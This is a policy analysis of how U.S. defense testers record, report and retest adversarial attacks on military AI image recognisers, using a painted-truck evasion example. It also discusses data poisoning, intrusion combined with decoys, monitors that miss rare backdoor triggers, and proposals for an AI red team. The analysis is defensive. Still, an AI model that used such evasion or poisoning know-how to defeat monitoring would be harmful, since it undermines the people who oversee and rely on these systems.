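Operational and live fire testers have to report how an attack affected the mission, whichever threat category they put it in. For a cyberattack they also record network addresses and the access they gained, and for electronic warfare they record signal power and timing. An effectiveness report suits an attack made with a painted roof much better than either of these lists, but no rule requires that report to go to the officials who decide whether the aircraft may connect to a military network.

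### What testers must record

A table in DoD Manual 5000.99 lists the minimum contents of a survivability report. For every threat category, testers must cover susceptibility, vulnerability, recoverability and injuries to users, and explain how these affect effectiveness and suitability. They must also record where the test departed from the approved plan.

For each action, successful or not, the cyber entries include the team's time on the keyboard, the addresses, the port and protocol, the tool, and the privilege level, meaning what the account the team was using could do. If an attack succeeds, the team adds evidence, the exact configuration of the target and the root cause. Testers also list the vulnerabilities they found, with any identifiers from public databases, a severity score, and whether anyone has installed a patch. Other entries cover which defenders noticed the attack, how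 they noticed it, how long it took, and how many alarms were false.

According to OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), the department's February 2025 guidebook on operational cyber testing lists the data requirements for the cooperative and adversarial assessments in separate appendices. The guidebook is interim guidance until the developmental and operational test offices issue a joint version.

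Many of the spectrum entries concern the jam-to-signal ratio, which compares the power of the jamming at the receiver with the power of the signal the receiver wants. Engineers usually give it in decibels:

J/S = 10 × log₁₀(jamming power ÷ signal power)

Testers report the jamming-to-signal ratio an attack needs, and how long the attack takes to do harm while the receiver's protections are working. The ratio is about 3 decibels when the jamming is twice as strong as the signal. Testers also report how long it takes to activate the right protection, and the effects on the system before and after it is activated.

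These manuals have no comparable list for effectiveness reports. For reports on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense refers testers to its general instruction and to manual 5000.96. For measures of effectiveness, it refers them to its *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), which covers test master plans, and adds some measures of its own, such as how well users recognise unexpected behaviour. The test master plan therefore settles much of an effectiveness report's content months earlier.

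### One painted pattern in three reports

In the trial, the recogniser found 18 of 20 plain trucks but only 8 of 20 with a computed pattern. Suppose the aircraft viewed half of each group from almost directly overhead at 60 metres, and the other half at a slant from 120 metres. The recogniser found 9 of the 10 plain trucks in each condition, but it found 2 of the 10 patterned trucks from overhead and 6 of the 10 at a slant. The specialists who computed the pattern had a full copy of version 14 of the recogniser, and the soldier noticed nothing.

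The table shows what testers could enter if they treated the pattern as a cyber threat, a spectrum threat, or a condition in an effectiveness test.

| Fact | Cyber report | Spectrum report | Effectiveness report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route of the attack | Address, port and protocol: empty | Hostile waveform: empty | Painted roofs, listed as a test condition |
| Access to the aircraft | Privilege level: none | No field | None needed |
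| Identifier and severity | No identifier; score doubtful | No field | None needed |
| Strength of the attack | No field | Jam-to-signal ratio: undefined | Detection falls from 0.90 to 0.40 |
| Timing | Time on keyboard: none on the aircraft | Time to effect: immediate | Time taken to find the convoy |
| Crew's reaction | Attack not detected | Protection never activated | Soldier noticed nothing |
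| Effect on the mission | 12 of 20 patterned trucks missed | 12 of 20 patterned trucks missed | 12 of 20 patterned trucks missed |
| Model version | Only as part of the "configuration" | No field | Only if the plan calls for it |
| The pattern itself | No field | No field | Only if the plan calls for it |
| Attacker's knowledge of the model | Only as a test assumption | No field | Only if the plan calls for it |
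| Miss rate by height and angle | Only as general mission data | Only as general mission data | 80% overhead, 40% at a slant |

Some of the empty fields are harmless, since anyone reading the cyber report can see why a port number doesn't apply to a painted roof. The numerical fields are more likely to mislead. Paint transmits no power, so the jam-to-signal formula requires the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. A tester who entered "0" to get past the field would be reporting that the jamming was exactly as strong as the signal.

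The severity score has a similar problem. DoD's example is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public formula that rates software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the tester has to choose whether the attacker reaches the target over a network, from a neighbouring network, through local access, or by physically handling it. Someone who paints a truck to hide it does none of these. If the tester chooses physical handling and rates the attack as difficult but very damaging to integrity, the score is 4.2. Choosing a network instead raises it to 5.9. The formula also has only three levels of damage to integrity, so a pattern that hides 60% of trucks could easily get the same score as one that hides them all.

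The cyber report does have some useful fields. To fill in "root cause", the engineers would have to find out why the recogniser fails, which an effectiveness report can leave open. The detection fields would show that nobody knew the aircraft was under attack. Testers also have to report any assumptions and white cards they used, so they could record that the specialists started with a copy of the model. Without that entry, a reader can't tell whether the enemy would first have to recover a crashed aircraft to get one.

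DoD's list is a minimum, so testers can add an annex with the missing facts. They could use DARPA's terms to describe the attacker's access to the model. OrangeSlices' *DARPA RFI*, a copy of a DARPA request for information, lists white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden box" access. "Hidden box" presumably means that the attacker cannot query the model.

The annex should give counts as well as percentages. Miss rates of 80% from overhead and 40% at a slant are far apart, but with ten trucks in each condition, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 17% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). A commander who relied on that evidence to order a slanted view on every flight might gain nothing.

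Much of this information should already exist. The Department of Defense requires test master plans to include model cards, short documents that describe a model's abilities, limits and measured performance. Test plans must also use version records to show how developers have changed the model. But these requirements apply to plans, so someone who has only the test report may never see this information.

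### From the test team to the authorising official

DoD requires program managers to send the results of cyber survivability tests to authorising officials, who accept a system's security risk on the department's behalf and give it an "authority to operate". The results must also go into three security documents: the security assessment report, the risk assessment report, and the plan of action and milestones, which lists weaknesses and sets dates for dealing with them. DoD applies these rules only to cyber results. For developmental testing, DoW requires the services to carry out cyber tests before every authorisation decision in a system's life.

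The authorising official will therefore learn about the painted roof as a matter of course if the planner calls it a cyber threat, but may never hear of it if the planner calls it an effectiveness problem.

It is not clear that the official needs to either enter the flaw in a plan of action or refuse authority to operate. A plan of action works well for a flaw with a patch, because someone can install the patch by a set date and close the entry. Retraining the recogniser doesn't give the same reason to close it, because another pattern may still fool the recogniser. The entry could stay open for as long as the aircraft is in service, or someone could close it after the first retraining and give a false impression of safety. Refusing authority to operate would ground an aircraft that may still find most vehicles.

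There is more reason to tell the official when other systems rely on the recogniser. Suppose the aircraft automatically posts "road clear" to a map that an artillery unit also uses. The painted roof then puts false information on a shared network, and whoever authorised the map should know how often that can happen. A short notice with the detection rates would be enough, and a program manager can send one whether the attack is tested as a cyber threat or as part of operational effectiveness.

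Information may soon flow the other way as well. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the operational test office's plan to use data from the authorisation process in its own assessments, which should save some duplicate testing. But if results on painted roofs never enter the security documents, an evaluator who relies on those documents will miss them, however thoroughly the documents cover network flaws.

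### The program manager, the operational test office and Congress

The program manager needs the results under either label, because the program pays for repairs and retests. The wording can still affect what happens after the aircraft is in service. DoD makes the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment responsible for processes to remedy "vulnerabilities" discovered in fielded systems. The painted roof clearly qualifies if a survivability report lists it as a vulnerability, but if an effectiveness report calls it "reduced detection of some vehicles," it could be mistaken for an ordinary limitation that crews have to accept.

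Operational test agencies write the main report, which combines their own findings with those of the live fire organisations. Because one agency sees all the results, this is the best protection against the painted roof being left out of both categories.

For cyber tests, the operational test office gets the underlying data as well as the test agency's conclusions. The Navy's test agency, OPTEVFOR, lists sending the data to the office before four more rounds of internal review. If the steps happen in that order, the office can examine the red team's logs before the Navy reaches its conclusions.

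The deadlines also differ. The cyber guidebook allows 30 days for delivering the raw data from a cyber assessment, separate from the 30-day limit for submitting test plans. This deadline doesn't cover the finished evaluation, which may take much longer. For survivability tests in general, DoD requires the plan to name who will receive the data and the date they get full access, but it doesn't set a standard number of days. For cyber tests during development, DoW lets each service decide when program managers deliver their reports, and to whom.

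If the developer retrains the recogniser every two weeks, data that arrive on the thirtieth day describe a model two versions old. The data are useful only if the report identifies the version, which is one of the facts that have no dedicated field.

By law, the department can't take a major defence program beyond low-rate initial production until the congressional defence committees have received the operational test office's report on it. The example aircraft's program is too small for this rule, so Congress would probably hear about the painted trucks only if the office put the aircraft on its oversight list and described the test in its annual report, or if a committee asked.

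### Retesting after the developers retrain the model

Cyber testers usually decide whether to repeat a test based on what has changed in the system's defences or in the threat. For a Navy system that has already had an operational cyber test, OPTEVFOR suggests asking whether the program has changed the system to correct the problems testers found, whether any changes have opened new attack paths, and whether new cyber threats have appeared. If all the answers are no, testers may not need to repeat the test, and an earlier verdict of "Not Cyber Survivable" stays in force.

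Suppose the engineers retrain the recogniser on desert pictures because the unit is moving to a desert. They haven't tried to fix the painted-roof problem, the aircraft has the same ports and data links as before, and intelligence analysts have reported no new threat, so the answer to all three questions is no. But the new model may have weaknesses the old one lacked, and nobody will know unless someone computes a new pattern against it. The handbook also suggests that testers consider skipping an application that runs in an environment they have already tested, provided it gives attackers no new way in. A planner could easily apply this to a new recogniser on an aircraft computer that has already been tested.

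The Navy's questions work better for a repair. If the engineers retrained the model specifically on trucks with the painted pattern, the answer to the first question is yes, and a retest follows. The testers might then repeat only the old attack. That is often a reasonable way to check a software patch, but it would miss any new pattern.

The AI manual deals with retraining more directly. It requires Department of Defense test plans to include the training schedule and identify which tests must follow when developers train a model. The agencies must support evaluation of any change in effectiveness caused by a model update or drift in field conditions. The manual also warns that training twice on the same data can produce different models, so even a routine rebuild could change which patterns fool the model. These duties apply to any system within the manual's scope, whether the planner calls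 the painted roof a cyber threat or an effectiveness problem.

The weak point is that the program manager decides which changes after fielding will trigger a new test. Suppose the trigger is that recall on ordinary pictures falls by five percentage points. Retraining could raise that recall from 0.90 to 0.93 but lower recall on patterned trucks from 0.40 to 0.25. The model would then be much easier to fool, but no new test would be required. A better trigger would include recall against patterns that specialists compute for the new version.

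Programs can't paint trucks and book flights every two weeks, but they could test in two steps. For each new version, software could compute fresh patterns, add them to a standard set of pictures and measure recall. The unit would fly again only if recall fell below a set level, or after a fixed number of versions, to check that results on screen still predicted results in the field. The Department of Defense already wants testers to automate security testing and regression testing (checking that a change has not broken something that used to work) as far as possible. It also lets testers reuse an approved plan for regression tests, which saves some paperwork. But the plan should let them change the pattern, or they will keep repeating an attack the developers have already trained against.

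### What the annual reports reveal

In its annual reports, the operational test office (DOT&E) has treated AI mainly as a matter of performance and change, and adversarial testing mainly as a matter of cyber. A fiscal 2024 summary of its strategy placed the "operational and ethical performance" of AI-enabled systems under the goal for weapons "built to change over time", and made survivability in contested environments a separate goal. The workforce section of the fiscal 2025 report has a similar split. The office wanted people who could integrate software and analyse data for AI-enabled systems, and more people to act as attackers in adversarial cyber tests.

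This may reflect how the office organised its chapters more than any decision about who should test attacks on AI. The office also completed a report requested by the Senate Armed Services Committee, titled "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability", which suggests that at least part of the subject falls under survivability. The report does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether it discusses evasion or data poisoning, or only ordinary cyberattacks.

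The timing also limits what the annual reports could contain. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 described the AI manual as forthcoming, so that year's tests predated testers' explicit duty to include evasion and poisoning. The duty began in December 2024 and covered a little under ten months of fiscal 2025. Testers may also have lacked the means to carry it out. According to Bertuca's (2025) *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, the fiscal 2024 report found that they lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for emerging technologies including AI, cyber and electronic warfare.

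In the fiscal 2025 report, the office judged 4 of 11 systems operationally effective and 6 of 12 survivable. The survivability failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities, and testers used cyber threats more than any other non-kinetic threat, ahead of spectrum threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. How testers classified a failure caused by a painted roof would affect which total it counted towards. If they reported it under survivability, a reader of the summary might well assume that someone had hacked the aircraft. If they reported it under effectiveness, it would be grouped with failures caused by unreliable engines and poor sensors.

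Outsiders can't tell how much the office withholds. It issued 43 reports in fiscal 2025: 28 evaluations of systems, 14 special or legislative reports, and an annual assessment of missile defence. Some went only to officials or Congress. The office identified the missile defence assessment as classified, but it did not say in its summary how many of the others were classified or controlled.

Some guidance is restricted too. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, list an appendix on developmental cyber testing of "specialized assets" as controlled unclassified information, which is not for general release. Readers need a department access card to open the appendix. The slides list no such restriction for the planned appendix on AI-enabled systems, which was to go online separately.

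Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a report that printed the pattern and named the model version would show an enemy exactly what to paint. The office could leave out both and still publish the fall in detection, the number of trucks, and whether the attackers had a copy of the model. Congress could then ask whether the aircraft was worth buying. The Russian army already seems to believe that painting roofs is worth trying, and an enemy would learn little more than that from the report.

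## Which way of dividing the work has the best case?

The best case is for a standing AI red team that serves cyber, live fire and operational testers, provided someone in each program must account for every likely attack on its AI. The red team would compute adversarial patterns and prepare poisoned models, and ordinary units would still measure the harm. A National Academies committee recommended much of this to the Air Force in 2023. Nobody appears to have tried the arrangements side by side, so the case for a red team rests on reasoning about particular attacks.

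The Pentagon has four main options. It could have cyber testers lead, have effectiveness testers lead, make attacks on AI a separate threat category, or split the work according to the path an attack takes.

### Putting cyber testers in charge

The U.S. Congress has come closest to assigning this testing to cyber testers. Its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI, including standards for testing. The policy must address model tampering, model extraction, supply chain attacks, hostile prompts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). This partly makes up for the AI manual excluding generative AI.

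The list doesn't name painted patterns, decoys or false sensor signals. It is open-ended, so the department may add them, but an official who worked only from the list would not consider a pattern painted on a truck's roof. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* requires a security framework that covers data poisoning, theft and "adversarial tampering" with AI systems. It is doubtful that paint counts as tampering, because the enemy never touches the aircraft.

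The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the new policy as an extension of existing cybersecurity frameworks, so cyber offices will probably do much of the drafting. Putting cyber offices in charge may also have more political support than the other arrangements, since Lawfare identifies AI security as an area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree.

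The act gave the department until 16 June 2026 to produce the policy and until 31 August to report to Congress on its AI security practices. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline. The report must identify gaps in protection against threats specific to AI, so it would be a natural place to settle who tests whether painted roofs can fool an AI system.

The best argument for having cyber testers lead comes from the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force study. The committee judged that the most likely attacks on military AI come through cyber access to its data, model, software or output. It wanted testers to keep all their traditional cybersecurity tests and add attacks on the AI component's availability, integrity and confidentiality. It also found that researchers studying attacks had assumed unimpeded access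 to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to get if the Air Force protects its systems properly. If so, good network security would prevent many attacks, and testers would not need to measure how the recogniser responds to them.

But an enemy may not need access to the aircraft's own model. According to the same chapter, attacks computed on a more accessible model may also work on the target, and an enemy can alter the scene in front of a sensor. The striped Russian trucks are a later example of altering the scene, although how well the stripes work is uncertain.

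The committee's main security measure, "zero trust", is also weaker against attacks that use paint. Under zero trust, every user, device and data source must keep proving its identity and its right to access the system. The committee expected such checks, applied to sensors and other inputs, to deal with most attacks on deployed systems. They could stop someone from feeding the recogniser a forged video, but a picture of a painted truck would pass every check because it really came from the camera.

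Cyber testers could reply that they can lead the work without doing all of it. They could bring in machine-learning specialists and ask an operational test agency to fly the aircraft. That would probably work well for hostile prompts and stolen models, but for painted roofs, the cyber organisation would manage a test in which others supplied nearly all the skills and equipment.

### Leaving attacks on AI to effectiveness testers

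Nobody appears to have published a full proposal for effectiveness testers to lead, so the position has to be inferred from the rules. The department's definition of effectiveness already includes enemy deception. Its directive on autonomous weapons has the operational test office evaluate whether testing was rigorous enough under realistic conditions, including "potential adversary action". The National Academies committee took this to mean that testers should consider attacks on AI alongside the other threats a system would face.

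Project Maven, which applied image recognition to military drone video, shows how users can judge a recogniser by its performance in the field. According to the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), the Maven team tested each model alone, then in an integration laboratory, then in live flights. Users accepted a model mainly when they and the team agreed that it performed adequately in operational conditions compared with existing systems without AI.

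Testers could make the same comparison under attack. In the earlier trial, the recogniser found 8 of 20 trucks that carried a computed pattern. If a soldier watching the video without the recogniser found 11, the unit would do better to turn it off when expecting patterned trucks. A cyber report could describe the pattern in detail without giving the commander this advice.

A lack of skills is a serious obstacle. "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E," one speaker told the National Academies committee about testing AI. Effectiveness testers also depend on aircraft being ready to fly. Another speaker said a flight-test delay held up what should have been a rapid test of an AI capability. The developers could have retrained the model by the time the aircraft flew.

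Effectiveness testers can answer part of this by starting work before the flights. The committee thought testers could do much of their work on an AI capability before anyone installed it in the finished weapon. The Department of Defense requires each program's integrated test team, which brings together the people planning its tests, to include experts in AI or autonomous capabilities. One or two experts could choose sensible patterns for a trial, but they would struggle to imitate an enemy laboratory that had spent months attacking the same recogniser.

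### Making attacks on AI a threat category

Attacks on AI could instead have their own category in full spectrum survivability testing, beside cyber, spectrum and kinetic threats. Nobody seems to have published this proposal either, but the current rules come fairly close, since they already require survivability tests of AI-enabled systems to include evasion and data poisoning. The department would only have to add a category with its own test plan, planning sub-group and list of data to record.

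The main advantage is that the attacks would be hard to overlook. A planner who found an empty section headed "attacks on AI" would have to fill it or explain why it was empty. Adding the section would take little effort, because the department could amend a manual without creating an organisation or asking Congress for a new law.

The category would fit awkwardly beside the others, though, because most of them describe the means of attack and this one would describe the target. Suppose an enemy uses a stolen password to replace the aircraft's recogniser. The means is cyber and the target is AI, so two groups could both plan the same test, or each could leave it to the other. As the armed forces put AI into more of their equipment, a growing share of attacks would fall into both categories.

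The department could reduce the overlap by limiting the category to attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds to its inputs. The category would then include the painted roof, the orange mark and the hostile prompt. Cyber testers would still handle the stolen password, and operational testers would still handle an inflatable tank that fools people as well as machines.

Any definition written now may also need frequent changes. The National Academies committee expected attacks on AI to develop as cyberattacks did in the early 2000s, when attacks evolved rapidly before defenders had comprehensive defences or a consistent way to classify them. The definition should therefore be reviewed often, but this is a poor reason to delay writing one, since the department is already buying systems with AI in them.

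Putting these attacks under a new heading would not give testers the skill to compute adversarial patterns. Without skilled attackers, testers could complete the section using only a few published patterns that the developers had already trained against.

### Splitting the work by path

The National Academies committee recommended research on red teaming in two scenarios. In one, the enemy fails to get past the cyber defences but uses camouflage, concealment and denial to influence the model's training or fool the finished model. In the other, the enemy tries to break in and then uses a variety of attacks on the AI. The committee offered these as research topics, so using them to divide work between test organisations goes beyond its recommendation.

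Under such a division, effectiveness testers would handle attacks by an enemy without cyber access, and cyber testers would handle attacks by one who breaks into the system. Existing teams could keep doing what they are good at, and certified cyber red teams would not have to stage physical attacks such as painting trucks. The Department of Defense already divides much of its guidance by subject, and its 2025 chart lists separate guides for cyber, AI systems, autonomous systems and software.

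Data poisoning is hard to assign to one group of testers. If an enemy parks marked trucks where an aircraft collects pictures for retraining, effectiveness testers would be responsible for testing the attack, because it needs no intrusion. But finding out whether the pictures reach the training set requires following them through the contractor's labelling process, which cyber testers are more likely to have access to.

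Supporters could answer that the teams can share results. For example, cyber testers who manage to copy the recogniser could give it to the specialists who compute patterns for the flights. This works only if someone schedules the cyber test early enough and budgets for the second team. Otherwise the cyber testers will report that the enemy could steal the model, and nobody will find out how much harm the theft could do.

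### A standing AI red team

The idea of a dedicated team predates the National Academies study. Defense One (2021) reported that Rena DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer, returned from an MIT fellowship hoping to join whichever office defended the service's algorithms, but no such office existed. DeHenre then proposed an "AI Red Team" of experienced operators who would attack the department's models as an adversary would, to find their vulnerabilities.

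Two years later, the National Academies committee made a more detailed proposal for red teams that would be independent but still integral to AI testing. The teams would imitate a peer enemy's abilities, assume that attacks could come at any stage from data collection to retraining, and focus on whether the mission could continue. Testers would then evaluate systems against the threats the teams found.

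This would give the department attackers who learned from one program to the next. A team that had fooled an aircraft's recogniser could try the same method on a ground vehicle. It could also follow one attack from a contractor's data to a painted truck, which a cyber team or a range crew would find hard to do alone.

In its chapter on technical risks, the National Academies committee called testing against every possible hidden trigger intractable. It suggested that testers instead make the model fail through a simulated backdoor attack and check whether a monitoring system notices the change in performance, which they could do without guessing the enemy's trigger.

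The committee proposed this for attacks that degrade overall performance, and it would work less well for the orange mark. If 1% of trucks carry the mark and the recogniser misses all of them, overall recall falls only from 0.90 to 0.891. A monitor that tracked average recall would probably not flag a drop that small, even if the marked trucks carried the enemy's missiles.

The committee also found that defences designed for known attacks are not effective against new ones, and that ordinary performance often falls as resistance to attack improves. It recommended research into this trade-off. A red team could invent new attacks, while other testers measured how much each defence reduced ordinary performance.

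Red teams would need someone with enough authority to make programs act on their findings. In 2022 the Air Force gave the commander of its 96th Operations Group a second job as chief of AI test and operations. The National Academies committee welcomed this but found that nobody below the service secretary and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces could make the necessary changes across both services. It recommended that a general or senior civilian serve as "champion" for AI testing and also direct the red teams.

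It also recommended a process for urgently changing models already in the field, and gave electronic warfare as one example to study. Units can request emergency reprogramming of electronic warfare equipment. Similarly, a unit that encountered a new paint pattern could request a retrained recogniser, and the red team could attack the new version before the unit received it.

Some of what the committee wanted has happened. It had complained that the operational test office had published no formal guidance on testing AI, and the office issued the AI manual in December 2024. DARPA's SABER program is funding a model red team, but it is a temporary experiment and doesn't belong to the Air Force.

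It is unclear whether the Air Force has appointed a champion or created a permanent AI red team. The service has acted quickly on such advice before. During an earlier National Academies study, the Air Force chief of staff put one general in charge of experimentation and set up new organisations before the study had finished.

A shortage of people is the biggest practical problem. Cyber red teams already have to turn down some requests, and an AI red team could have a longer queue because the specialists it needs can also work for technology companies. A program manager who had to wait a year might field an aircraft without the test.

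The team could attend only the tests of systems whose failure would do the most harm, and publish attack software and sets of patterns for other testers to use on small programs. But it would have to keep the patterns up to date, and smaller programs would still get a weaker test than larger ones.

### Attacks that fall between teams

A roof painted to fool an AI can go untested without anyone deciding to leave it out. The cyber team omits it because nobody breaks into a computer, and the spectrum crew omits it because paint transmits nothing. The operational testers assume that the live fire organisation has covered it, since the AI manual assigns evasion to that organisation. The live fire planners find no instructions for testing paint and assume that the operational testers will use camouflaged trucks anyway.

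Teams can also miss an attack that they have each tested in part. Suppose the example aircraft gets a thermal camera, and its software rejects any apparent tank without a warm engine. The enemy breaks into the ground station, turns off the heat check, and puts inflatable tanks in a field. Testers might get these results:

| What the testers count | Heat check on | Heat check off |
|---|---|---|
| Real tanks found | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
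| Inflatable tanks reported as real | 2 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Effectiveness testers who fly the aircraft with its normal software see two false reports and conclude that the decoys rarely work. Cyber testers who turn off the heat check and fly over real tanks see no loss of performance, so they may rate the flaw as minor. The danger appears only when someone tests the intrusion and the decoys together.

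Statisticians call a test with all four combinations a factorial design. Testing every pair of attacks this way becomes expensive as the number of attacks grows, since 12 attacks make 66 pairs. Planners can shorten the list by looking for pairs in which one attack removes a defence against the other, as the intrusion does here.

The table below gives the likely result of each arrangement for the painted roof and for the intrusion with decoys.

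| Arrangement | Painted roof | Intrusion with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber testers lead | Easily missed, because nobody breaks in | They find the setting but may not try decoys |
| Effectiveness testers lead | Tested, but perhaps with a weak pattern | They try decoys but may leave the heat check on |
| Separate threat category | Hard to overlook | May be left out, because neither step exploits the model |
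| Split by path | Tested if both teams agree on the boundary | Most likely to be missed, because each team tests half |
| Standing AI red team | Tested if the program asks for the team | Most likely to be found, if the team includes cyber specialists |

A red team handles the combined attack best but does little for a program that never asks for it. A separate category creates a clear duty to test the painted roof but may isolate it from related attacks. The two would work well together, because the survivability plan would require the test and the red team would supply the attackers.

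Someone would still have to check the whole plan. The program's integrated test team is a good candidate because it already brings together the different kinds of testers. Its chair could sign a list of likely attacks and pairs of attacks that gives, for each, the responsible tester or the reason for leaving it out. The list could be wrong, but an official reviewing it would at least see that no tester had been assigned the painted-roof attack. The department could require this without waiting for a permanent red team.

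The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, would create a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including those found in testing. If the program defined vulnerabilities broadly enough, a unit that lost a convoy because of painted roofs could warn others with similar recognisers. But officials might read the proposal more narrowly because it is in the bill's cybersecurity part.

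The draft would also have the department review its cybersecurity responsibilities and reorganise them where needed to make accountability clearer. This could help with intrusions, but a review limited to cybersecurity would not settle which attacks belong in effectiveness testing.

Another section would require new policies on AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force, including rules for testing and "rapid revalidation". The current directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover the unarmed example aircraft, but the new policies could if artillery used its coordinates. Quick retests would suit a recogniser that developers retrain every two weeks. According to the House Armed Services Committee summary, the policies would also cover human involvement, but the summary doesn't assign the testing of attacks on AI to any organisation.

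According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), by mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The May proposals could therefore still change or be dropped before the bill becomes law.
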